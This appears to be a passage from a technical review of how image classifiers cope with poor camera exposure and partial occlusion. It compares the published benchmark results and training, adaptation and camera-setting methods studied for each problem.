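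These figures all combine brightness with other changes. A high ISO tends to add grain, a wide aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and lamps can change the colours. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens with a deployed camera than to the effect of any one corruption.

### What a badly exposed photograph loses

Shifting brightness in software alters a photograph that already recorded the scene well, and the shift is reversible until pixel values clip. Changing the exposure, however, alters what the camera records.

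Underexposure also differs from subtracting a constant, because halving the light roughly halves every pixel value. In the sixteen-pixel grid, 40 would become 20 and 240 would become 120, so the difference between them would shrink from 200 to 100. Cameras then apply a tone curve, which changes the exact numbers, but underexposure still reduces contrast as well as brightness.

The more serious loss comes from random variation in the number of photons a sensor counts, which is about the square root of the average count. If a leaf sends 10,000 photons to one pixel and a faint spot on the leaf sends 10,500 to another, the random variation is about 100, so the difference of 500 stands out clearly. With a hundredth of the light, the pixels receive about 100 and 105 photons, and the random variation is about 10, twice the difference between them. Software can multiply both counts by 100, but this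 multiplies the random variation too, so the spot stays lost in noise even though the brightened picture has the right average brightness.

Overexposure loses detail through clipping in the sensor itself. If two pixels receive 10,000 and 10,500 photons, doubling the light should give counts of 20,000 and 21,000. But if each pixel can count only 12,000 photons before it fills up, both record 12,000. Baek and colleagues point out that the camera's noise reduction and colour correction can work only with the signal the sensor delivers.

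An underexposed photograph therefore combines a brightness problem with a noise problem. Noise training might help with a dim picture that the camera has amplified, even though it did not reliably help with brightness shifts. It is not obviously useful for a highlight that has lost its texture. Both claims are predictions, because the experiments with re-photographed pictures did not compare noise-trained networks.

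Lost image information explains only part of the drop in accuracy. DINOv2-g correctly classified 84% of the automatically exposed screen photographs, while ResNet-50 correctly classified only 32% of the same files. Most of those photographs evidently still showed enough of the object to identify it, but ResNet-50, the smaller network, could not use that information. On the prints, DINOv2-g scored 63% and ResNet-50 scored 18%.

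At the shortest shutter time, loss of information is the more likely cause of errors. In a test by Baek and colleagues, a program took six shots at 1/1000 of a second and kept the one on which a ResNet-18 was most confident. The network correctly labelled 71.2% of the pictures shown on a screen but only 2.1% of the printed ones, because the lamps lighting the prints, unlike the screen, were too dim for such a short exposure. With six shots at random settings instead, accuracy on the prints was 26.9%.

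### Training and adaptation in software

Developers most often prepare a network for lighting changes with colour jitter, which randomly alters the brightness, contrast and colours of training images. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, they used colour jitter, inverted bright pixels and reduced the number of colour levels. They also tried AugMix and DeepAugment, two stronger methods that blend or distort training images in many ways, and training on real photographs from the half of ImageNet-ES not used for testing.

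| Training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, cropped, resized and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with colour jitter and the two other changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment as well | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Originals and camera photographs, half each | 51.8% | 55.8% |

The set of changes that included colour jitter raised accuracy on the camera photographs by less than a point, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of jitter from that of the other changes. Adding the stronger methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost six points but slightly lowered it on the camera photographs. Only training on real photographs raised accuracy on the test photographs substantially, by about six points. The training photographs were taken in the same room, with the same screen and camera, as the test photographs, so the gain could be smaller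 with a different camera.

AugMix and DeepAugment may still help against poor exposure. A different ResNet-50, trained with both methods and on a larger image collection, scored 53% on automatically exposed screen photographs, compared with 32% for the ordinary one, though the larger collection may account for part of that difference. Software shifts may not be hard to train against either, despite the small gain from colour jitter, since Li and colleagues' networks kept a certified accuracy of 70% after training on random shifts.

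A more ambitious approach learns what lighting changes look like from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this model-based training, and used it for brightness changes in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). A second network, G, first learns to turn a picture taken in one condition into a plausible version taken in another, such as a bright street sign into a dim one. A setting δ controls which version it produces. The classifier then trains on the results, and in the strictest form it trains on the version that causes the largest loss:

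minimise over θ the average of max over δ of L(G(x, δ), y; θ)

This has the same form as adversarial training, but the program searches among realistic lighting changes instead of small changes to individual pixels. Unlike colour jitter, G can learn effects with no simple formula, such as uneven shading or glare. But G learns only the variation in its examples, so if the darkest examples show signs at dusk, the classifier gets no practice with signs at night. This training also can't teach the classifier to recover detail that the camera never recorded, although it can teach it to rely on whatever detail remains.

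Other methods adapt the classifier while it is in use. Baek and colleagues tested three methods that update batch normalisation's averages from the new photographs, one of which also adjusts other parameters. With automatic exposure, ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen pictures fell from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the prints it rose from 13.1% to at most 20.0%. EfficientNet-B0 gained nothing on either set. One likely difficulty is that a batch can mix photographs taken in different light, so their shared average doesn't suit any one of them.

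Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested seven existing methods that adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to each test picture by comparing copies altered in software. Adding copies with different brightness, hue and saturation lowered accuracy for all seven methods on the screen photographs, by between 0.3 and 8.1 points. On the prints, six methods did slightly worse and one gained 0.05 points. Altered copies can't recover light that the original photograph missed, and they gave CLIP little help in using the light that the photograph did record.

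### Choosing camera settings for the classifier

If the photograph is the problem, the system can take a better one. Lens, a method Baek and colleagues introduced in 2025, photographs the same scene with several camera settings and runs the classifier on every shot. It keeps the shot for which the classifier gives its top class the highest probability. It needs no labels and does not change the classifier.

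The table compares Lens with automatic exposure and with the single manual setting that gave the best average accuracy across all twelve classifiers and both datasets.

| | Screen, automatic | Screen, fixed | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, fixed | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 49.5% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 38.2% | 43.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 90.7% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
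| Average of twelve | 59.8% | 73.4% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

Lens raised accuracy for every classifier over automatic exposure, often by more than any of the changes to training had. On the prints, 24.1 points of the average 25.6-point gain came from replacing automatic exposure with one better fixed setting, and choosing a setting for each scene added only 1.5. The researchers picked the fixed setting using the test labels, which inflates its accuracy, and a setting that suits six lamp arrangements in a laboratory would not suit both noon and midnight. Still, the comparison suggests that poor automatic settings caused more of the loss on the prints than not choosing a setting for each scene.

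For 37% of the combinations of print and lighting, ResNet-50 mislabeled the shots from all 27 settings, so even a perfect choice of setting would not fully solve the problem. On the screen pictures, at least one shot worked in 92.4% of cases, compared with 86.0% on the original files. The 92.4% overstates what any real selection method could achieve, because it allows 27 attempts at each picture and uses the correct label to choose among them.

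Confidence is also an imperfect guide, because a network can be confidently wrong about a badly exposed picture. Im and colleagues instead measure how closely CLIP's internal features for each shot match their averages and spread on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their method keeps several of the closest shots, makes altered copies of each, discards the least certain predictions and takes a majority vote among the rest.

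With this method, CLIP reached 87.9% on the screen photographs and 67.3% on the prints. Automatic exposure gave 49.0% and 37.7%, and Lens alone gave 82.5% and 61.1%. Combining Lens with the best of the other adaptation methods gave 84.9% and 65.2%, two to three points below this method. On the screen photographs, the method matched CLIP's accuracy on the original files (87.6%), but on the prints it was about 20 points lower.

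These methods need time and a scene that stays still. All 27 shots took 2.41 seconds, six random settings took 0.53 seconds, and the 18 fastest took 0.16 seconds in total. With the 18 fastest, Lens lost almost no accuracy on the screen pictures, but EfficientNet-B0 fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints, because those 18 did not include the long exposures that dim subjects need. A pedestrian may move noticeably even in half a second. Im and colleagues suggest their method for fixed security cameras, inspection and computer-assisted surgery, where the camera can often photograph the same view several times.

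## How much does occlusion cost, and what does it depend on?

How much occlusion lowers a classifier's accuracy depends on how much of the object is covered, which parts are covered, how finely the cover is broken up, and what the cover looks like. Covering 60% of an image with random black squares lowers the accuracy of some recent classifiers by less than ten percentage points, but covering fewer than 10% of the pixels can cause an error if the cover is in the right place.

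### The occlusion curve and its area

Researchers measure the severity of occlusion as a share of either the object or the whole image. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, use three levels: nothing hidden, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) uses OccludedPASCAL3D+, a set of pictures with added occluders that hide 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the object. A share of the image is easier to set exactly but is a poorer measure of how much of the object is hidden. If a car fills a quarter of the image, a mask over 30% of the image could hide all of the car or none of it.

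Testing at many severities gives a curve of accuracy against the share hidden. The area under the curve, with the share running from 0 to 1, is the average accuracy over all severities. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, cover from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%, which gives 21 accuracies, A₀ to A₂₀. They then divide the area by the clean accuracy A₀:

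normalised area = (1/A₀) × (1/20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁)/2

If accuracy is 80% on clean images, 60% with half the image covered and 10% with all of it covered, the averages of neighbouring points are 70% and 35%. Their mean is 52.5%, and dividing that by the clean accuracy of 80% gives a normalised area of about 0.66.

A classifier that does well on clean images cannot reach a normalised area of 1, because it can only guess once the whole image is covered. Like the robustness score, the normalised area makes weak models look better than they are. Guessing among 18 equally common classes gives an accuracy of 5.6%, which is 16% of a weak model's clean accuracy of 34.8% but only 6% of a strong model's 93.3%.

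### Real occluders

Kassaw and colleagues built the Image Recognition Under Occlusion benchmark (IRUO) by cropping objects from video frames in which other things really blocked the view. It has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, such as parrot, tiger and person. They fine-tuned each network on unoccluded images only, then tested it at all three levels of occlusion.

| Network | Nothing hidden | Up to half | More than half |
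|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% |
| Swin, with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% |

DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, and Mixup means training on blends of two images. The others are convolutional. CompositionalNet, the only network here designed to handle occlusion, did worst. It had done better in earlier tests on vehicles, and Kassaw and colleagues suggest that it did worse here because the scenes and classes were more varied.

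A network's accuracy on unoccluded images predicted its rank under occlusion well. At the highest occlusion level, every network in the table lost between 29 and 35 percentage points of accuracy. The networks differed more in the share of their unoccluded accuracy that they kept, which was 67% for Swin and 59% for ResNet-50.

Occlusion probably caused only part of this loss. For a comparison with people, Kassaw and colleagues drew a subset of 552 images, with equal numbers from each class and occlusion level, and left out small and blurred ones. Between the lowest and highest occlusion levels, ResNet-50 dropped 17.4 points on this subset, compared with 32.5 on the full benchmark, and Swin dropped 16.8, compared with 29.7. Objects that are mostly hidden in a crowded video are often small or blurred as well, so the drop on the full benchmark also includes the effects of size and blur.

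Twenty people each labelled 200 images from the subset, with no strict time limit. With two outliers excluded, they averaged 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0% at the three levels, compared with 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2% for Swin. Each level has 184 images, so a three-point gap is five or six images, too few to show that people were better.

### Solid and scattered covers

People had a clearer advantage when the cover was full of holes, which Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion. To measure it, they find the share of each covering pixel's neighbours that are not part of the cover, then average those shares. A solid box therefore scores near zero and a wire fence scores high.

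Kassaw and colleagues drew solid grey boxes, grids and slanting lines over unoccluded pictures and compared Swin with people. With 70% to 90% of the picture covered, Swin nearly matched people on boxes but fell well behind on grids and lines. The two kinds of cover differed by about nine points. In another test, which used evenly spaced squares, Swin was further behind people with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 or 16 pixels. The paper gives fences and leaves as examples of diffuse occlusion, but these tests used only drawn patterns, with five observers in each.

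The network's patch size may explain this. Swin first cuts an image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Suppose a cover hides half of all pixels. If it consists of evenly spaced single pixels, every patch loses half its content. If it consists of 16-pixel squares that line up with the patches, half of the patches stay intact, and the network can use those.

Van Woerden and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP. They collected about 50 pictures for each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered them with plain grey in five patterns. The patterns were dots 1 to 3 pixels wide ("snow"), short streaks ("rain"), a cover that slides in from the left, six vertical bars, and random cells of a grid. The table gives normalised areas.

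| Model | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Sliding cover | Bars | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| PE-Core, transformer | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

PE-Core, a newer model of the same kind, lost 21.6 points when bars covered 80% of the image and 60.2 points when rain covered the same share. The two CLIP models have the same clean accuracy, so normalisation can't explain the transformer's lead of about 22 points on snow and rain. The two models differed by less than three points on the sliding cover, which leaves one side of the picture intact.

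The accuracy lost to occlusion depends on the grain of the mask. In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu (2023) varied the grain from large chunks to single pixels and found a U-shaped curve, with accuracy lowest at medium grain for both pretrained networks and people. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are very similar, so a single missing pixel is easy to fill in, while a large missing chunk leaves other parts of the object whole. Lu also had a program fill in the hidden pixels before classification. This helped with fine and medium masks but misled both networks and people when the mask was coarse and the program had to invent whole parts.

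Occlusion that covers scattered single pixels is almost the same as salt-and-pepper noise, which also replaces scattered single pixels. Noise training might therefore help against such fine occlusion even if it does nothing against a large object such as a lamp post, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Retraining only the last layer

In zero-shot classification, CLIP can classify vehicles without training pictures of them by comparing its features for an image with its features for each class name. Van Woerden and colleagues compared this method with two ways of training a CLIP model on 16 pictures per class. One changed only the final layer, which turns image features into class scores, and the other changed the whole network.

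| Training | Clean accuracy | Normalised area, snow | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The last column is the product of the other two. (The study's abstract gives the final-layer model's clean accuracy as 88.0%, which would raise its average to 31.7%.)

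Much of the fall from 54% to 36% comes from dividing by the retrained classifier's higher clean accuracy. Averaged over all snow levels, it was right about as often as the zero-shot classifier. It did better on clean pictures but worse at some intermediate levels, such as 30% snow cover, where its accuracy was 43.1% compared with 49.1% for zero-shot. Some robustness did disappear, although these figures come from single runs on a test set of only about 540 pictures.

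Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that robustness to occlusion arises mostly in the early and middle layers. This could explain why retraining the last layer did not improve robustness, but not why it reduced it. Both classifiers receive identical features from the frozen layers, so the loss must come from how the new final layer weighs them. With 16 clean pictures per class, that layer probably learned to rely on details that distinguish the tanks in a clear view, which snow breaks up more than any other cover does. With the sliding cover, the normalised area fell only from 76.0% to 73.9%, and average accuracy rose from about 42% to 62%.

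Training the whole network also lowered the normalised area for snow, but the trained network was at least as accurate as the zero-shot classifier at every snow level. A developer who chose by normalised area alone would pick the less accurate classifier.

### What the cover looks like

The amount of false evidence a cover adds depends on its appearance. Kassaw and colleagues drew artificial covers over unoccluded IRUO pictures and compared these covers with real occluders. The table gives accuracy when more than half of the object is hidden.

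| Cover | ResNet-50 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 54.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| White box | 50.3% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Box of random noise | 46.0% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Pasted object | 41.3% | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| Box with zebra print | 40.5% | 35.9% | 76.2% |
| Real occluder | 46.8% | 57.4% | 59.4% |

Occluding images with zebra print instead of a black box cut DeiT's accuracy by more than half but hardly affected Swin's. Zebra is one of the 23 classes, so the print may well have pushed DeiT's predictions toward that class.

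For the two transformers, most artificial covers were much easier than real occlusion. Swin's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.5% at worst with artificial covers of up to half the object, and to 75.1% with real ones. Part of the gap may come from the smaller and blurrier objects in the real images.

Kassaw and colleagues found that model rankings under artificial and real covers agree more than random rankings would. This is weaker than their conclusion that artificial covers are good enough for ranking models. For example, the original vision transformer, ViT, ranked eighth of fourteen when real covers hid up to half the object, but last with every kind of artificial cover.

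The texture of the cover also matters when a network has to make fine distinctions. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, tested a DINOv2 transformer on 196 types of car, hiding up to 90% of the picture behind cutouts of foliage, rubble or smoke. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or plain grey covering the same area. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network showed these regions on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but often on the cover itself when it was foliage or rubble.

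Even the colour of a plain occluder affects how well older networks perform. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition models*, drew horizontal lines over about a quarter of 80 objects. Standard convolutional networks did better when the lines matched the colour of the object or background than when they were black. Transformers and recent convolutional networks did about equally well with both. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that black squares made a ResNet-50 more likely to predict "crossword puzzle", because a line that blends in adds less misleading evidence.

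### Transformers and convolutional networks

In a 2021 experiment by Naseer and colleagues, cited in Coggan and Tong's *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* (2024), covering half of the image with random black patches cut a convolutional network's accuracy from about 75% to under 1%. Transformers did far better in such tests, possibly because they combine information across the image differently. A convolutional filter combines each point with its neighbours, so an occluder's values spread into the features around it, and the network connects distant parts of the image only in later layers. A transformer can combine any two patches from its first layer and can learn to give an occluded patch little weight.

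Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, call this ability patch selectivity and tried to teach it to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Patch Mixing divides a training image x_A into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and replaces a random share r of them with squares from another image x_B:

x̃ = (1 − M)·x_A + M·x_B

M is 1 in the replaced squares and 0 elsewhere. The target label is mixed in the same proportion, so if r is 0.3, the network should give a probability of about 0.7 to the label of x_A and 0.3 to that of x_B.

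When the researchers inserted foreign squares into test images, ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin. After Patch Mixing, it matched an ordinary Swin. But that test repeats the change used in training, and the gains were much smaller on other kinds of occlusion:

| Network | Clean | Pasted objects | Simulated scenes | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 83.1% | 49.4% | 21.9% | 48.4% |
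| ConvNeXt, Patch Mixing | 83.2% | 50.1% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Swin | 83.2% | 60.4% | 20.5% | 44.3% |
| Swin, Patch Mixing | 82.9% | 60.2% | 18.2% | 48.2% |

In the last two columns, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's top five. For the real photographs, the researchers moved painted blocks and cardboard in front of household objects. Patch Mixing closed less than a point of the 11-point gap on pasted objects. In a smaller pair of networks, it closed 1.3 points of a 9-point gap. Swin beat ordinary ConvNeXt only on foreign squares and pasted objects. ConvNeXt did better in the simulated scenes and, at this size, on the real photographs. Lee and colleagues call the difference between the two architectures "incontrovertible", but their results don't show it for occlusion in general.

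Later work mostly finds that convolutional networks have caught up with transformers. King and colleagues report that transformers were far more robust than ResNet to their coloured lines, but that ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers. In *D-Feat Occlusions*, Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025) blacked out random 16-by-16-pixel squares in pictures from 158 ImageNet classes. With 60% of the picture gone, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 78.9% and Swin's from 88.7% to 83.9%. They conclude that the two are similarly robust, which is roughly true up to 60%, but with 80% gone ConvNeXt scored 57.3% and Swin 71.9%. On 300 photographs of real occlusion, ConvNeXt did better, scoring 82.0% to Swin's 77.0%.

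The old gap between transformers and ResNet therefore came partly from ResNet's older design and training recipe. ConvNeXt is also purely convolutional, but it has a newer training recipe and a newer design, including an input layer that cuts the image into patches. Transformers still seem to have an advantage when very little of the image is visible or when pieces of other images cover it.

### Hiding the parts that matter

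Random squares usually leave some of the most useful parts of an object visible, but an attacker can choose which parts to hide. Lu searched for the most harmful masks in two ways. Differential evolution combines candidate masks and keeps those that do the most damage. Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients to map the regions that most support its prediction, which shows where to place the mask. Hiding fewer than 10% of the pixels was enough to fool classifiers.

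Unlike adversarial stickers, Lu's masks add no misleading pattern, so the errors they cause show that a classifier may depend on a small part of the image even when much of the object is still visible. For example, a network that identifies a dog's breed mainly from its ears may fail when a hat covers them.

### Training and repair

*Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) points out that standard test sets contain little occlusion because photographers tend to choose clear views. Occlusion training can therefore make a network better at recognising occluded objects without raising its score on these sets.

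Mallick and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can fill in missing regions, to try to teach classifiers what an occlusion hides. In one method, they removed parts of objects from training images, filled the gaps with Stable Diffusion, and trained on the results. In the other, they gave the classifier some of Stable Diffusion's internal features in addition to its own. They compared both methods with simpler kinds of training, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels.

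| Training | ConvNeXt, 80% blacked out | Swin, 80% blacked out | ConvNeXt, real photographs | Swin, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occlusion | 57.3% | 71.9% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| Parts blacked out | 59.3% | 72.8% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Parts replaced from another image | 62.9% | 72.4% | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| CutMix | 67.4% | 77.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Parts repainted | 69.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
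| Diffusion features | 70.2% | 78.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% |

Every kind of occlusion training helped on the real photographs, and the simple methods achieved most of the gain. The best diffusion method beat the best simple one by 2.2 points for ConvNeXt and 0.8 for Swin, or about seven and two photographs out of 300. These differences are too small to show that diffusion adds anything. On the blacked-out images, diffusion features beat CutMix by almost three points for ConvNeXt, but they require running a large generative model for each picture.

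Gijzen and colleagues' method, OASIC, deals separately with the missing evidence and the distracting texture. It works in three steps:

1. A detector compares each region of the picture with regions from clean reference images and gives it a score for how unfamiliar it looks. The program paints the most unfamiliar regions plain grey.
2. The average score over the picture serves as an estimate of how much is hidden.
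3. The program picks a classifier from a pool. Each was fine-tuned with random grey covers up to a different maximum, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the program takes the one whose maximum is closest to the estimate.

The pool of classifiers is useful because no single one did best at every severity; each did best when the hidden share was close to the maximum in its training. The full method raised the area under the occlusion curve by 23.7 points over a classifier trained on clean images and by 18.5 points over one trained directly on images with vegetation in front of the subject.

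These results come from artificial covers on photographs of cars, and they depend on the detector. With 20% of the image covered by foliage, the detector gave a random covered pixel a higher score than a random uncovered one about 96% of the time. With 80% covered, this fell to 67% for foliage and 58% for rubble, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The method would probably also work poorly when one car hides another, because the occluder would look familiar.

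Coggan and Tong found that training a convolutional network on any of three kinds of occluder, with artificial or natural shapes, made it more accurate on occluded images. Only training with natural shapes made its pattern of accuracy across different occluders more like people's, and natural textures increased the similarity further. They caution that some training occluders resembled the test occluders more than others did, so the accuracies don't show which training works best on a new kind of occluder.

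### When the label is gone

Enough occlusion makes the right answer impossible to work out. If v is the visible part of an image, including the background, the best possible classifier chooses the label with the highest probability given v. Its accuracy is the average of

max over y of P(y | v)

and no training can beat it. The label is recoverable when v clearly favours one answer. This depends on the choice of labels as well as the size of the cover. A mask over the digits of a speed limit sign leaves "speed limit" recoverable but not the limit itself.

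Kassaw and colleagues call a model robust if its accuracy falls not much faster than the best possible accuracy does. Nobody can compute the best possible accuracy for photographs, so they use human accuracy as an estimate. On the subset that people labelled, human accuracy fell by 14.7 points between the lowest and highest levels of occlusion. Swin's fell by 16.8 points, 2.1 more than people's. ResNet-50's fell by 17.4 points, so by this measure its main problem was low accuracy in general, and occlusion added only a little more.

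If people can reliably name an occluded object, the image still contains enough evidence to identify it, and a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to use that evidence. But if people can't name the object, the image may still contain enough evidence that they missed or had no time to use.

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with circles, leaving between 7% and 100% of the picture visible, and asked 27 people to sort them into 16 categories. Several of the 24 networks tested beat the human average on the occluded pictures, and most of those that did were trained on images with text. But people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which probably lowered their scores, so their average on heavily covered pictures isn't an upper limit on how accurately those pictures can be classified.

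People and the best networks confused similar things, such as dogs with bears, which is compatible with having too little evidence. Weaker networks often answered "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the circular covers resembled them, which suggests that these networks used the wrong evidence.

Naming a partly hidden object is also easier than reasoning about what hides it. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 vision-language models on questions about occlusion in 1,365 composed scenes. All scored well below people, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning closed the gap.

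## Does training on many kinds of damage close the gaps?

Training on many kinds of damage closes many of the gaps, but mostly for corruptions that resemble something in the training images. It has made networks far more accurate on low-contrast and foggy pictures. It improves accuracy on partly covered pictures less reliably, unless the training images are partly covered too.

The simplest remedy for corruptions that a developer already knows about is to train on them, and it works well. Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all ten corruptions in their benchmark, including colour changes, rotations and squares that cover part of the image. Its average robustness score was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 for noise, from 0.87 to 0.98 for contrast and from 0.94 to 0.97 for brightness. But this network was no better than the ordinary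 one against adversarial attacks, and both scored 0.02 when the attacker knew the network and used the fast gradient sign method.

### Leaving one corruption out

Leave-one-out training estimates how well a network would classify images with a corruption its developer had not thought of. Researchers train a network on all but one of a list of corruptions, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every corruption on the list.

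When Laugros and colleagues left noise out of training, the network scored 0.83 on noisy images, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the one trained on everything. Training on the nine other corruptions gave only about an eighth of the gain from training on all ten. When they left out brightness shifts, the score on brightness-shifted images still rose from 0.94 to 0.97, as high as with those shifts included, perhaps because the training images still had colour and contrast changes. They report at least a slight gain for every corruption left out, but the small squares used to test occlusion left almost no room for one.

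Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 and often found far more protection. They trained each network at the same severity as the test, left snow and motion blur out of training for technical reasons, and did not include occlusion. The table shows how many percentage points each corruption took off clean accuracy. The last column lists the training corruptions with the most similar effect on an image.

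| Missing corruption | Ordinary network | Trained on the others | Closest relatives in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 28.5 | 2.0 | Speckle and impulse noise |
| Gaussian blur | 23.5 | 1.0 | Defocus, zoom and glass blur |
| Pixelation | 23.1 | 1.8 | The blurs, which also remove detail |
| JPEG | 16.2 | 7.4 | Pixelation |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 5.3 | Fog |
| Fog | 6.3 | 4.9 | Contrast |
| Brightness | 1.3 | 1.4 | None obvious |

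Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from whether training included a corruption similar to the one being tested. Laugros and colleagues had started with three noises and four blurs, but kept only Gaussian noise and defocus blur because training on one member of each group protected against the rest. Leaving out Gaussian noise therefore left no noise in the training set. In their earlier test, a network trained on speckle noise scored 0.97 on Gaussian noise, so training on one similar corruption protected far better than training on nine unrelated ones.

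Training on fog seems to protect against low contrast better than the reverse. Training that included fog removed more than half of the accuracy drop from low contrast, while training that included low contrast removed less than a quarter of the drop from fog. This may be because foggy images also contain faint objects, while low-contrast images lack fog's cloudy pattern.

### AutoAugment

Developers can also vary the training images without copying the corruptions in the test. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image operations, such as rotations and colour changes, selected by a search program to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark tests both, and trained networks with the remaining operations.

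| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 96.9% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 96.4% | 69.8% | 74.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% | 44.5% | 56.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 78.3% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| JPEG | 80.1% | 81.4% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 70.7% | 58.3% | 68.1% |

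AutoAugment's results are the best evidence that varied training can avoid the trade-offs of Gaussian augmentation. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy from 82% to 57%, while AutoAugment raised it to 95%. On ImageNet, AutoAugment reduced the accuracy drop from brightening from 6.5 points to 3.2. Pixelation was the only CIFAR-10 corruption on which AutoAugment lowered accuracy, from 73% to 71%, and on ImageNet it raised accuracy on pixelated images by ten points. On CIFAR-10 shot noise, however, AutoAugment reached only 78%, compared with 92% for Gaussian augmentation.

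The gain on contrast may not come entirely from transfer. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) warn that some of AutoAugment's many other operations could still be correlated with the test corruptions. For example, AutoAugment can equalise an image, which changes its contrast by spreading its grey levels over the full range.

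Yin and colleagues also found some frequencies at which the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one. They doubt that varied training images alone will solve the problem and suggest combining them with changes to the network's design or its loss function.

### From covered images to noise

Noise training may do little for occlusion, and training on covered images may not reliably help with noise either. Cutout, the simplest method of this second kind, covers a random square of each training image with the dataset's average colour. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that it usually raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but had no consistent effect on corrupted ones.

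On CIFAR-10, Cutout with a 12-pixel square gave one network a mean corruption error 27% higher than without Cutout. With a 16-pixel square, the error was almost unchanged, and a second type of network improved by 5% to 9%. On ImageNet, Cutout made ResNet-50 slightly worse on all three noises but made the larger ResNet-200 slightly better.

Newer methods of the same kind give similar results. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle, and with CutMix. On a scale where AlexNet's error is 100, the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 76.6 with Random Erasing and 76.9 with CutMix, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. Both methods raised clean accuracy by about one point.

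The sixteen-pixel grid shows why covering squares might not teach a network to resist noise. The edge scorer, with weights of −1 and +1, gives a score of 1,280. A texture scorer can get the same score from the faint difference between neighbouring columns, but it needs weights of −8 and +8.

Cutout lowers both scores to 960 when a square of the grid's average grey covers any corner quarter of the image. But noise with σ = 20 typically moves the edge score by 80 and the texture score by 640. Training on covered corners would therefore give no reason to prefer the edge scorer, even though it is eight times less sensitive to noise.

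Real networks seem to behave similarly. When Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns to test images, they found that Cutout tended to make the early layers use fine detail but did not make the final predictions less sensitive to changes in it.

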